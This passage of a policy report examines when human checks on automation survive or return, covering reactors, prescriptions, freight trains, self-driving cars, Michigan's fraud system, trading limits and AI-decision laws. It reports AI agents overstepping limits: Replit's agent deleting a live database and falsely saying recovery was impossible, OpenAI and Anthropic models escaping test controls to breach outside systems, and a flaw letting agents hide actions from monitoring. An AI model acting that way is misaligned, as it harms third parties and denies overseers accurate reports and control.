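The operators' wages at the large plant are tiny compared with the value of the electricity, but at the small one, wages alone could make the electricity too expensive to sell.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has relaxed the requirement for new designs through a new licensing rule, Part 53, which took effect on 29 April 2026, according to American Action Forum (2026). The law firm K&L Gates explains that a developer can use an analysis of its own plant to set the number of licensed operators. The rule also lets a plant adjust its output automatically in response to outside signals, which the older rules do not allow.

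The biggest change applies to reactors that can meet the safety criteria without anyone taking action in an accident. According to another law firm, Perkins Coie, these plants may use "generally licensed" operators instead of operators the NRC licenses individually. An operator is still there, but safety no longer depends on what they do. Lifts changed in a similar way when a door that stayed shut between floors replaced the operator's attention.

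Existing large reactors can keep operating under the older rules. Their operators use simulators to practice for accidents they rarely face at work. Licensed operators can still make an accident worse. At Three Mile Island in 1979, operators misread the reactor's state and cut back the emergency cooling that the plant had started automatically. If engineers can design a reactor that stays safe without human action, the old staffing rule may add little protection.

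### Prescriptions

In the US, most stronger medicines require a prescription from a licensed practitioner, and a pharmacist checks the prescription before dispensing the medicine. Renewing a prescription for a blood-pressure tablet that a patient has taken for years can seem like a formality, but it takes a clinician's time and often requires an appointment.

In January 2026, Utah began a pilot in which an AI agent from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions for 192 drugs for chronic conditions. Patients upload identification, choose a pharmacy in the state and pay $4, according to Healthesystems' *Utah AI Prescription Renewal Pilot* (2026). The agent can renew only medicines that a licensed clinician has already prescribed. Physicians were to review its output for the first 250 patients, according to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). Utah also agreed not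 to enforce its unprofessional conduct laws against Doctronic if the company kept to its contract. The state therefore had to relax both the rule that a clinician must decide and the rules that hold clinicians accountable.

Clinicians responsible for medical licensing in Utah say the state's AI prescription-renewal pilot blindsided them, according to Medical Economics' *Can AI safely renew your patients' prescriptions?* (2026). In April, the state's Medical Licensing Board wrote to the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which runs the pilot. In May, the office considered whether to require the agent to see a patient's existing health record. Its *Policy Memorandum* (2026) compared the information available to the agent with what US clinicians routinely have when they renew a prescription. The comparison is reasonable, but if clinicians' own checks are poor, it can hold the software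 to the same poor standard.

After five months, physicians were still reviewing the agent's decisions. It had recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. At those rates, the agent would recommend renewal for 180 of 250 patients, and physicians would disagree with about 16 of those recommendations. Some disagreements may have been trivial, but the physicians were evidently doing more than signing off, and without them those 16 renewals would go through.

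The physicians worked for Doctronic, so the state has started an independent review. The sample is also too small to rule out rare harm. Even if none of 250 patients were harmed, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 1.2%.

If physicians stop reviewing prescriptions, pharmacists will still check them, but they don't always catch dangerous ones. In 2016, the *Chicago Tribune* tested 255 pharmacies with pairs of drugs that are dangerous together, and 52% sold them without a warning. A pharmacist had to be involved in each sale, so the required sign-off often took place even though the check failed.

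### Freight trains

US freight trains usually carry an engineer, who drives, and a conductor, who is responsible for the train and its cargo. Large railways wanted the option of running trains with only an engineer to save the conductor's wages. For decades, union contracts did more than federal rules to keep conductors on trains.

The Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) has changed its position on train crew size twice. In 2016 it proposed a minimum crew of two, partly in response to two accidents involving oil trains. A train with a one-person crew had rolled into Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, in 2013 and killed 47 people. Later that year, a train with three crew members hit a derailed train at Casselton, North Dakota, and nobody died. The rail union SMART cites these accidents as evidence that larger crews are safer. But the Lac-Mégantic train was unattended when it rolled away, and Canadian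 investigators couldn't conclude that a second person would have prevented the disaster.

In 2019 the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) withdrew a proposed rule on train crew size. It said that railways had a strong safety record without such a rule and that the rule could obstruct innovation, according to FreightWaves' *Federal Railroad Administration nixes proposed crew size mandate*. The FRA reversed course under a new administration, although the evidence had changed relatively little. In 2024 its *Train Crew Size Safety Requirements* required two people on most trains.

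The rule was still in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, in August 2026. It exempts trains that an operator drives by remote control, and allows smaller railways to start or continue some one-person operations. In April, Georgia Central Railway asked permission to run one-person crews on two routes, according to PolicyRisk (2026). First Coast Railroad filed a similar request.

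It is harder to say how often the second crew member prevents an accident. In 2016 the FRA acknowledged that it had no reliable statistics on whether one-person crews were safer or less safe. Railways have since installed systems that can stop a train automatically before some collisions and derailments, which partly replaces a conductor's warnings to the engineer. But a conductor can also walk back along a stopped train to find a fault or help at an accident, which these systems can't do.

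### Which conditions keep a check in place

Six conditions might explain why these checks lasted. The table compares the checks with the flight engineer's position, which airlines eliminated. The entries are judgements, especially those about cost.

| Condition | Second pilot | Nuclear launch crew | Reactor operator | Prescriber | Second train crew member | Flight engineer (removed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
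| Same duty binds every competitor | Yes | No | Yes | Mostly | Mostly | Not after 1965 |
| A licensed person is answerable | Yes | Yes, under military law | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Small share of total cost | Probably | Yes | At large plants | Not for routine renewals | Less so on small railways | Probably |
| An organised group defends it | Yes | No | Little sign of one | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| There is time to decide | Usually | Only minutes | Usually | Yes | Sometimes | Usually |
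| Failure is severe, visible and attributable | Yes | Yes | Yes | Sometimes | Yes | Yes |

Someone is answerable for each of the five surviving checks, and nearly all of them guard against severe and visible failures. But the flight engineer's job met both conditions, had a determined union behind it, and was still eliminated, so these conditions can't be enough to save a check. The unions did delay the change. United, for example, flew the 737 with three people in the cockpit for about 13 years.

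The flight engineer differed from the second pilot mainly in the first condition. After 1965, no general rule required a third crew member in new aircraft, so United paid for one on its 737s while competitors flew the same aircraft with two. Every airline has to pay for a second pilot, so the cost puts none of them at a disadvantage. In the two-firm game described earlier, a rule like this keeps either firm from gaining by dropping the check alone.

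Nuclear weapons are an exception, since no enforceable rule binds rival states. But a state that launched by mistake could be destroyed in return, so keeping people in control of launches can make sense whatever its rivals do.

Recent loosening fits the cost condition. In 2026, regulators relaxed or reconsidered checks for small reactors, routine prescription renewals and small railways, where one person's time is a larger share of the cost. They kept the same checks for existing large reactors, new prescriptions and most freight trains. This suggests that a check may erode first in the cheapest and most routine work, while the general rule stays in place.

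The time people have to decide seems to matter least to whether a checkpoint survives, since the nuclear check has survived with only minutes available. Time may matter more to whether the check works, because an officer who has a few minutes to act on an order can confirm that it is authentic but can't investigate whether it is wise.

Six cases are too few to distinguish between six explanations, and the burden of proof may matter more than any condition in the table. Airlines removed the flight engineer after regulators accepted that two people could do the work safely. The second pilot stayed because nobody could show that one person could do it safely. At the FRA, the burden of proof shifted when the government changed. In 2019 the agency wanted evidence that a crew-size rule was necessary, whereas railways that now want smaller crews generally have to show that they would be safe.

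### Coding, payments and medicine

AI agents meet these conditions to very different degrees, depending on their work.

| Condition | Coding | Payments | Medicine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same duty binds every competitor | No | For some payments by regulated firms | Mostly, with exceptions such as Utah's |
| A licensed person is answerable | No | Usually a licensed firm, not a person | Yes |
| Small share of total cost | Less so as agents get faster | For large payments | Not for routine renewals |
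| An organised group defends it | No | Little sign of one | Yes |
| There is time to decide | Usually | Usually | Yes for renewals |
| Failure is severe, visible and attributable | For a deleted database, but not for a stolen password | For a large theft, but less so for a wrongly refused refund | Sometimes |

Coding has almost none of the protections that kept the second pilot in the cockpit. No common rule requires a programmer to approve an agent's commands, and programmers don't need a licence. Many programmers want fewer approval prompts, whereas pilots organised to keep a colleague. Anthropic also didn't have to convince a regulator before it made auto mode the default in Claude Code, although it published tests when it did so.

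A large bank transfer is more like the cases where checks survived than the web shop's $15 refund is, because review costs little compared with the sum at risk and the loss is easy to see. In medicine, the checkpoint already exists, so a company has to ask for an exception. Utah shows that a company can get one, but that a regulator can demand evidence before the human review ends.

None of the six conditions requires the person to be good at catching errors. Making someone answerable can even preserve an ineffective check, because the institution then has a person to blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone", in which a human operator takes the blame for a system they barely controlled. For this reason, a firm could keep an approval step for years even if its reviewers approved everything.

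Airlines and nuclear plants partly guard against this by testing pilots and operators in simulators, where an instructor can cause a failure and see whether they respond correctly. Such tests work only if people take them honestly. In 2014 the US Air Force found that dozens of missile launch officers had been involved in cheating on their proficiency tests. Anthropic's experiment with a dangerous command similarly tested people who approve an agent's actions, and 86% failed. A law requiring such approval could keep the step in place for as long as the second pilot has lasted, but reviewers would still catch few dangerous commands unless someone tested them and acted on the results.

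## Automated authority withdrawn after failures

A check that a firm has removed can come back after something goes wrong. A rollback is the return of decision authority from a machine to people, or a new limit on the machine, after a failure. It usually happens in four steps:

1. the failure becomes visible;
2. someone with the power to act attributes it to the automation;
3. that person or organisation withdraws the machine's authority or narrows it;
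4. the authority returns on new terms, or never returns.

The process can stall at any step. A failure may stay hidden, a firm may blame an employee instead of the software, and the people harmed may have no power to stop it.

Outsiders often learn about AI agents' failures late. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* (2026) describes 59 public reports, collected by the security company Manifold, of agents taking harmful actions their operators hadn't intended. The median time from an agent's first action to disclosure was 70 days, and only 24% of the incidents came with a full account of the cause. Firms may have limited their agents before disclosing the incidents, so the 70-day median doesn't show how quickly they withdrew authority.

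### Uber brings back the second operator

Uber's self-driving test cars originally carried two people. One sat behind the wheel, ready to take over, and the other recorded unusual events on a laptop. In September and October 2017, Uber gave both jobs to the person behind the wheel. A new tablet had made the recording simpler, and smaller crews let the company run more cars. On 18 March 2018, one of the cars killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona.

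The operator had been streaming a video on her phone and looked down for nearly a third of the trip, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Its investigators calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react in time. Uber's cars had driven that route about 50,000 times, but the software did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

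Uber had weakened other defences too. It had switched off the Volvo's built-in emergency braking because of possible radar interference, and its own software waited a second before braking hard, to avoid reacting to false alarms. In both cases, Uber relied on the operator to step in. But supervisors rarely looked at the video from inside the cars. The few checks they made between April 2017 and February 2018 caught 18 operators breaking the phone policy.

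Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash, and Arizona's governor suspended its permission to test a week later. When Uber resumed in December 2018, it put two people in each car again and installed a camera that sounded an alert if the driver looked away for several seconds. It also turned the Volvo's emergency braking back on and cut the maximum speed from 45 mph to 25. Because Uber made these changes together, we can't tell how much each one contributed.

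Earlier warnings included 37 other crashes and incidents involving Uber's test cars between September 2016 and March 2018, most of them minor, according to IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*. Uber removed the second operator during that period. Arizona had not asked the companies testing there for safety data, so it had little basis for stepping in sooner.

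Only Uber brought back the second operator after the crash. Waymo began driverless rides in the same metropolitan area about two and a half years later.

### Cruise loses its driverless permits

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi in San Francisco. The taxi ran over her and stopped. Its sensors did not detect that she was underneath, and it then pulled over, dragging her more than 20 feet.

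According to the US Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California, in *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, Cruise left the dragging out of its written report to the federal regulator. Its employees had tried to show officials a video of the crash, but the part with the dragging did not play. They sent a copy later that day but never corrected the report. Cruise paid a $500,000 criminal fine and accepted three years of compliance terms.

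California suspended Cruise's driverless permits 22 days after the crash. The California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) says the state acted mainly because the cars were not safe for the public and Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Cruise could still test with a safety driver, so the suspension in effect restored the human check. Robotaxis had gained full access to San Francisco only two months earlier, according to Automotive Fleet's *DMV Suspends Cruise Deployment in San Francisco* (2023), although the city had asked the state to impose safety requirements before allowing them to expand.

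Cruise never resumed driverless rides for the public, and its owner, General Motors, stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024. GM (2024) cited growing competition and the cost of expanding, not the crash. But California's suspension had kept Cruise off the market while Waymo, which was still authorized to operate in the state, continued to grow.

### Michigan's false fraud findings

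The Uber and Cruise crashes were single events with one victim each, but an automated system in Michigan harmed tens of thousands of people over almost two years before the state stopped it. From October 2013, the state's unemployment agency used a $47 million system called MiDAS to decide whether benefit claims were fraudulent. MiDAS flagged 53,633 cases. The state later reviewed 22,427 of them and found that 93% of the fraud findings were wrong, according to the Associated Press (2017). By then, people had paid penalties and lost wages and tax refunds.

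Signs of trouble appeared well before the agency acted. A backlog of appeals peaked at more than 26,000 in April 2015, according to FOX 17 (2016), though it had started to grow before MiDAS launched. Government Technology reports that the system often lacked some of the data it needed, and that officials should have known this more than a year before they stopped relying on it.

The agency also had a financial reason not to check its fraud findings closely. A fund made up mostly of fines from those findings grew from $3.1 million in 2011 to $155 million, according to a report in the AI Incident Database. False findings brought in money too, so checking would have taken staff time and reduced the agency's income from fines.

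The agency stopped issuing automated findings in August 2015, as a critical state audit approached and press attention grew. A 2017 settlement of a federal lawsuit made the change binding, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017). Employees now review and issue every finding, a spokesperson said in The Guardian's *Inside Michigan's faulty unemployment system that hit thousands with fraud*.

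Repairing the damage took much longer. By August 2017 the state had reversed about 44,000 of more than 62,000 cases, was refunding $20.8 million, and had dropped criminal charges against 186 people (Associated Press, 2017). In January 2024, more than ten years after MiDAS launched, a court approved another $20 million for about 3,000 people (Carr, 2024). That is about $6,700 each before any legal fees. The group was small partly because a 2019 ruling limited it to people from whom the agency had first collected money on or after 9 March 2015 (State of Michigan, 2022). This excluded anyone who had first lost money in the system's first 17 months.

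Involving staff didn't guarantee a correct decision either. In another group of cases, MiDAS flagged the claimant and employees then worked on the case, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *UIA reviewing remaining cases of potential fraud identified by computer* (2017). The state reviewed what appear to be the same cases, about 28,000 of them, and by May 2017 had reversed 47.5% of those it had looked at that year, according to the agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). That rate is far lower than 93%, though staff may have handled different kinds of cases. Even so, a rule requiring employees to issue each finding could leave many people wrongly accused if the employees mostly trust the computer's output.

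### Markets keep automated trading but limit it

After two well-known failures in US stock markets, regulators let automated trading continue but put limits on it. In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index was briefly down almost 1,000 points, or about 9%, before it recovered most of the loss. US regulators' joint report traced the fall to a market already under stress and a large automated sell order that took no account of price. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% away from those of a few minutes before. An automatic five-second pause in a key futures market helped stop the fall.

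The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) approved automatic pauses in the trading of individual stocks about five weeks after the crash. It later replaced them with price bands that prevent trades too far from recent prices. In November 2010, it adopted a rule, proposed before the crash, that requires brokers to check orders automatically before they reach the market and block those that exceed preset limits or look like mistakes.

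That rule was already in force on 1 August 2012, when faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital sent millions of unintended orders. Knight lost over $460 million in about 45 minutes. Before the market opened, its systems had sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but Knight hadn't designed them as alerts and nobody acted on them. Staff then made the problem worse by removing new software from the servers where it was working correctly. The SEC found Knight's controls inadequate and fined it $12 million in October 2013, the first time it had enforced the rule. By then investors had rescued Knight, and it had merged with a competitor.

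No person could approve orders one at a time at these speeds, so bringing back human approval would have meant giving up most automated trading. Pauses and order limits took the place of human approval. They have lasted, but they can also cause problems. On 24 August 2015, nearly 1,300 pauses made it hard for traders to work out what some funds were worth.

### Replit and Amazon

In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a company's live database, and the company's founder described the incident publicly as it happened. Within days, Replit's chief executive apologised and Replit began automatically separating developers' test databases from live ones. It also promised a mode in which the agent could discuss a plan without changing anything. The founder restored his data, although the agent's messages had wrongly stated that this was impossible.

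Separating the databases is a stronger limit than the instruction the agent had ignored, but Replit didn't reduce the agent's autonomy overall. In September 2025, the company released a new version that it advertised could work alone for up to 200 minutes.

Amazon tightened its checks on AI agents even though it disputed that AI had much to do with its failures. It attributed the outage involving its Kiro agent to user error, saying an employee's access had been misconfigured, but it began to require a colleague's review before anyone could get access to live systems.

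In March 2026, the *Financial Times* reported that Amazon, after a series of outages in its online shop, would require senior engineers to approve AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues. Amazon replied that only one of the incidents had involved AI tools and that none had involved code written by AI. If that is right, the outages are weak evidence that AI-assisted changes needed a special check. Outsiders can't check Amazon's account without its incident records, and it isn't clear how widely any such rule applied or whether it lasted.

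### Pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic

In July 2026, OpenAI's models bypassed controls meant to keep them off the internet during security tests and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI identified its own agents as the likely attackers about a week after the attack ended and four days after Hugging Face disclosed it. According to Axios, OpenAI then paused part of its training for two weeks.

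OpenAI paused again in September, this time halting training of its latest models. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites in unexpected ways* (Condon, 2026) reports that the announcement came hours after OpenAI disclosed that agents searching government websites over the summer had gone beyond their instructions. In one incident, agents took public information from the SEC and posted it elsewhere online. OpenAI itself later attributed the pause to the model that had gained unauthorised internet access through a configuration error.

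The second pause lasted 11 days. Before resuming training on 1 October, OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape from its research systems. The agents found previously unknown software flaws and ways onto the internet, which OpenAI says it fixed. According to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, OpenAI also improved its monitoring and shutdown systems and barred internet access during the training of its most advanced models.

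The internet ban is the clearest new limit on what the models can do. The other improvements are harder to assess. Earlier in 2026, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, reviewed OpenAI's internal systems and found several weaknesses, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI says it has fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations hadn't verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI announced the restart three weeks after it happened, so outsiders had no chance to question the new terms beforehand.

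Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three outside organisations during misconfigured security tests. The first breach was in April, about three months before the disclosure. In a post at the end of August, the company said it had halted external cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. It later decided to delay training its next model, but that was not a withdrawal after a failure, because the company said no incident had prompted the delay.

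Customers' agents kept their existing permissions during these pauses, though some customers tightened the limits themselves. Several large and mid-sized US banks have restricted their internal agents since the Hugging Face attack, according to unnamed sources in Hindustan Times' *US banks tighten AI agent controls after OpenAI and Hugging Face incidents* (November 2026). The banks are limiting which systems agents can reach, which credentials they hold and how long they can run. One source said the attack had shown that written instructions alone may not stop an agent. None of the banks had suffered such an incident, so a failure at one firm can lead others to act before they are harmed.

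The banks are also reviewing ways to disconnect a malfunctioning agent and testing how to keep work such as loan processing going without it. A bank that can't process loans without its agents would find it hard to switch them off, even after a clear failure.

### What the cases have in common

| Case | Harm before the reversal | Delay | Who forced it | What lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uber, 2018 | One death | One day | Uber, then the governor | Two operators when testing resumed, at Uber only |
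| Cruise, 2023 | One pedestrian run over and dragged | 22 days | State regulator | No return to public driverless rides |
| Michigan, 2013–15 | Tens of thousands of false fraud findings | About 22 months | The agency, under press and audit pressure | Employees issue each finding |
| Flash crash, 2010 | Over 20,000 trades at extreme prices | Five weeks to the first new rule | Regulators | Automatic pauses and price bands |
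| Knight Capital, 2012 | Over $460 million, borne by Knight | 45 minutes to stop, 14 months to the fine | Knight, then the SEC | Enforcement of checks on orders |
| Replit, 2025 | One live database, later restored | Days | Replit, after a public complaint | Separate test and live databases |
| Amazon, 2025–26 | Several outages, AI's role disputed | Unclear | Amazon | Review before access to live systems |
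| OpenAI, July 2026 | Break-in at Hugging Face | At least a week | OpenAI, after the victim's disclosure | A continuing review of agents' activity |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | Limited unauthorised internet access | Apparently less than a day | OpenAI | No internet access in frontier training so far |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Breaches at three organisations | About three months to disclosure | Anthropic | Unclear |

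The delay runs from the failure, or from the first harm where there were many, to the reversal unless the table says otherwise.

Reversals were fastest where one event had an obvious victim and the organisation running the machine could switch it off. The amount of harm mattered less. Michigan's system harmed far more people than either car crash, but most of those people had no way of knowing that the same thing was happening to thousands of others.

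People took back the decisions in only a few cases. Uber brought back its second operator, Michigan had employees issue the findings, and California allowed Cruise to test only with a safety driver. In the other cases, the system kept making decisions, but within tighter limits. A rollback for AI agents is therefore more likely to mean a sandbox or a blocked connection than having a person approve each action. That may be better, because people catch few dangerous commands.

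All of these cases are well known because someone reacted to them. A failure that no one traced to a machine would not appear in the table, so the table can't show how often failures lead to a rollback.

### Whether rollbacks offset creep

A simple model shows what rollbacks can and can't do. Suppose that a firm lets *g* more agents run without approval each month and now has *A* of them. Each has a chance *f* of failing in a given month. A share *v* of failures is noticed and blamed on the agents, and each time the firm puts a share *r* of its agents back under approval. It then withdraws *f* × *v* × *A* × *r* × *A* agents a month on average. The number of unsupervised agents stops growing when this equals *g*, which happens at roughly

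*A* = √(*g* / (*f* × *v* × *r*))

The table uses invented figures, with two more agents a month and a 1% monthly chance of failure unless stated.

| Situation | Unsupervised agents | Failures per year | Failures noticed per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| All failures noticed, half the agents withdrawn | 20 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| A quarter noticed, half withdrawn | 40 | 4.8 | 1.2 |
| All noticed, an eighth withdrawn | 40 | 4.8 | 4.8 |
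| All noticed, half withdrawn, new safeguard halves the chance of failure | 28 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

Rollbacks stop creep in this model, but only at a level where failures keep happening. When the firm notices only a quarter of its failures, it has twice as many but sees half as many, so its record looks better even though its agents do more harm. A weak rollback also doubles the number of failures. The most encouraging result is in the last row, where a new safeguard lets the firm run more agents with fewer failures. Stock markets have tried to add such safeguards, as has OpenAI with its internet ban.

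The model treats all failures as equally bad and assumes that the firm's willingness to delegate never changes. In practice, cheaper and more capable agents probably raise *g*, but a frightening incident can lower it temporarily, as seems to have happened at the banks.

Evidence since the summer of 2026 suggests that rollbacks have slowed creep in some places but not reversed it overall. OpenAI's second pause lasted less than two weeks, and the company told Condon's agency that it expects to "hit pause" again. Anthropic made automated approval the default for more customers within weeks of its own pause. All the major US banks still use agents. Eurasia Review's *The Cloud Is Back, Who Lets The AI Act Again?* reports that on 17 November Microsoft began releasing Copilot Autopilot, an agent with its own identity and memory that follows up on recurring work and asks for human review of important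 actions.

How a deployer restores an agent's authority also matters. An opinion piece in Eurasia Review draws a lesson from a Microsoft outage in November that was unrelated to AI. The city council in Hamilton, New Zealand, kept its online payment services closed after Microsoft began restoring the connection, and reopened them one at a time after its own checks. An agent that restarted automatically might repeat a purchase it had already made. A deployer could avoid this by restoring read access first and holding new payments until someone had confirmed which earlier ones went through.

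### Harms that would not trigger a rollback

Harm spread across many people is the easiest to miss. Suppose the refund agent wrongly refuses 1% of 100,000 requests a year, at an average of $15 each. A thousand customers lose $15,000 in total, but none loses enough to justify investigating or hiring a lawyer. The shop keeps the money, much as Michigan's agency kept its fines. The reversal in Michigan took 22 months, even though people there lost far more than $15 each.

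Slow harm leaves no single event to react to. If the share of wrong refusals rose from 1% to 1.2%, the shop would have to check about 43,000 decisions from before the rise and another 43,000 from after it to have a good chance of detecting it. Reviewers lose their skills even more slowly, and that loss can make a later rollback useless.

Irreversible harm may well trigger a rollback, but too late for the people already affected. Uber's second operator could protect only later pedestrians, and a firm that cuts off an agent after it leaks a customer database can't recover the data. If one failure could do unacceptable damage, the limit has to be in place beforehand. A broker's automatic order checks, for example, block a faulty order before it reaches the market.

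## How law can require a human decision, and how it loosens

Firms are often slow to limit a system before its first failure, because they pay for the limit every day and the accident it guards against may never happen. A law can require the limit. Some laws, such as the staffing rules for aircraft, reactors and freight trains, also reserve a decision for a person. Other rules apply across industries, and most of them protect people from decisions that software makes about them.

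### What a legal duty changes

A duty that binds every competitor takes away the advantage of dropping a check first. In the two-firm game, a fine above 1 was enough to make a firm with an internalised harm *h* of 2 keep its check, but only if its rival kept its check too. If the rival drops its check, the firm earns 6 by keeping its own and 8 minus the fine by dropping it, so the fine must be above 2 to make keeping the check the better choice whatever the rival does.

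These figures assume that regulators catch every offender. If they catch one in ten, the fine has to exceed 20 to have the same effect as a fine of 2 that every offender receives. A start-up with few assets may be unable to pay that much, so an order to stop using the agent could deter it better.

When the law requires a human decision, the requirement also has to be removed in public. A manager can turn off a firm's own approval step in a minute without telling anyone outside the firm, but a government has to publish a proposal to repeal a legal duty, and opponents can object before legislators vote. A firm can still weaken the legal check privately by keeping the required person and giving them no time to think.

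### Article 22 and the meaning of "solely"

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018. *Article 22 Automated individual decision-making, including profiling* gives people the right not to be subject to "a decision based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects on them or affects them to a similar degree. An automatic refusal of an online credit application is a standard example. *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling*, a guide from Ireland's Data Protection Commission, lists three exceptions: the person expressly consents, the decision is necessary for a contract, or EU or national law authorises it. Under the consent and contract exceptions, the person can still ask for human intervention and contest the decision. The maximum fine for a breach is €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is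 higher.

The word "solely" could let a firm avoid the rule by having an employee click "confirm" on every decision. Guidelines that EU data protection authorities endorsed in 2018 rule this out by requiring meaningful involvement from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision.

The EU's highest court, the CJEU (2023), dealt with a related gap in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company. A woman asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her after a lender turned her down. SCHUFA explained its method only in broad terms, citing trade secrecy, and argued that its customers made the decisions.

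The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case said banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. If only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, and the bank generally couldn't. The court also called Article 22 a prohibition in principle, so a firm can break it even if nobody complains.

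Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the judges relied on the German court's description of how lenders behave, so another firm could dispute how strongly it relies on a score. The obvious evidence is how often its staff depart from the score, but that figure alone doesn't show whether anyone is reading the files. Approval rates for permission prompts have the same limitation.

### Britain's new rule and the EU's stalled one

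The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but it has since replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, according to Eduverse's *Automated individual decision-making*. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which made the change, firms can now let software alone make most significant decisions without meeting one of the three exceptions. They must tell the person about the decision, let them contest it and provide human intervention on request. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. The Act defines a solely automated decision as one without "meaningful human involvement", so adding a token signature still doesn't exempt a decision from these rules.

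Under the new rule, a person may become involved only after the decision, and only if someone asks. Suppose software makes 10,000 decisions and gets 500 wrong. If one in ten people affected by an error appeals, and a reviewer corrects 80% of the errors appealed, the appeals fix 40 errors and leave 460. A reviewer who checked every decision beforehand would need to catch just over 8% of the errors to do better. Even the inattentive testers in Anthropic's experiment caught at least that share of dangerous commands. But that reviewer would have to check 10,000 decisions instead of perhaps a hundred appeals.

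In November 2025 the European Commission also proposed loosening Article 22, in a package called the Digital Omnibus. One change would have let a firm treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, criticised this as a move away from the general ban. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, also objected.

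National governments seem to have dropped the changes to Article 22 from their first compromise text, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). They agreed on their negotiating position in October, and White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* mentions no change to the article. Talks could not begin until the European Parliament had settled its own position, so the original Article 22 still applied in the EU in December 2026.

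### Article 14 and its postponement

The EU's AI Act sets separate rules for systems it classes as high-risk, which include software for hiring, dismissing staff and assessing credit. Article 14 requires the companies that build these systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

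Article 14 doesn't usually require a person to approve each decision. The exception is software that identifies people remotely by their faces or other physical traits. Two people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, though some police and border work can be exempt.

Article 14's provision on automation bias may achieve little by itself. In Wu and colleagues' survey, developers who knew of a security incident were more likely than others to approve an agent's actions without close review. The article also doesn't specify what share of errors an overseer must catch.

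Most of these duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, mainly because the technical standards that companies needed weren't ready. According to Digital Policy Alert, the EU adopted the amendments on 29 June 2026 and they took effect on 27 July, six days before the original deadline. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers.

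The EU took about eight months to postpone the duties, not much longer than Anthropic took to turn auto mode from an optional preview into a default, so public lawmaking isn't always slow. The delay may have been easier to pass than the changes to Article 22 because nobody yet relied on the duties it postponed.

### California's dismissal law

California's No Robo Bosses Act became law on 30 September 2026 and applies from 1 July 2027. Under the text in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026), an employer may not "rely solely" on an automated decision system to discipline or dismiss an employee. If the employer relies primarily on the system, a person must corroborate the decision. The reviewer can use the data behind the system's output or other information, such as personnel files and witness interviews. If the reviewer can't corroborate the output or finds it misleading, the employer can't use it.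 The employer must also give the employee a written notice, and the employee can ask for a description of the data.

The Act doesn't define "primarily". In a case about the review, once someone shows that the employer used such a system to make the decision, the employer must prove either that it didn't rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules.

Lawmakers narrowed the law before passing it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier bill in October 2025 as "overly broad" (Elletson, *Calif. Gov. Vetoes Regulation Of AI In Employment Decisions*, 2025). That bill would also have covered hiring, promotion and independent contractors (National Law Review, *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*, 2026). The 2026 bill then lost its protections for gig workers and a provision that would have let workers sue (ITPro, *California bans firing by ‘robo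 boss’*, 2026). The law leaves enforcement to the Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors, and sets a civil penalty of $500 per violation. A union can also waive the law in a collective agreement that provides its own protection from algorithmic management.

### Green's objection

Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, argues that requiring human oversight can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies. Some restrict solely automated decisions, some stress that officials may depart from the software's advice, and others demand meaningful human involvement. All of them depend on people noticing when the software is wrong. Green reviews evidence that people often follow bad advice, override good advice and gain little from explanations of the advice.

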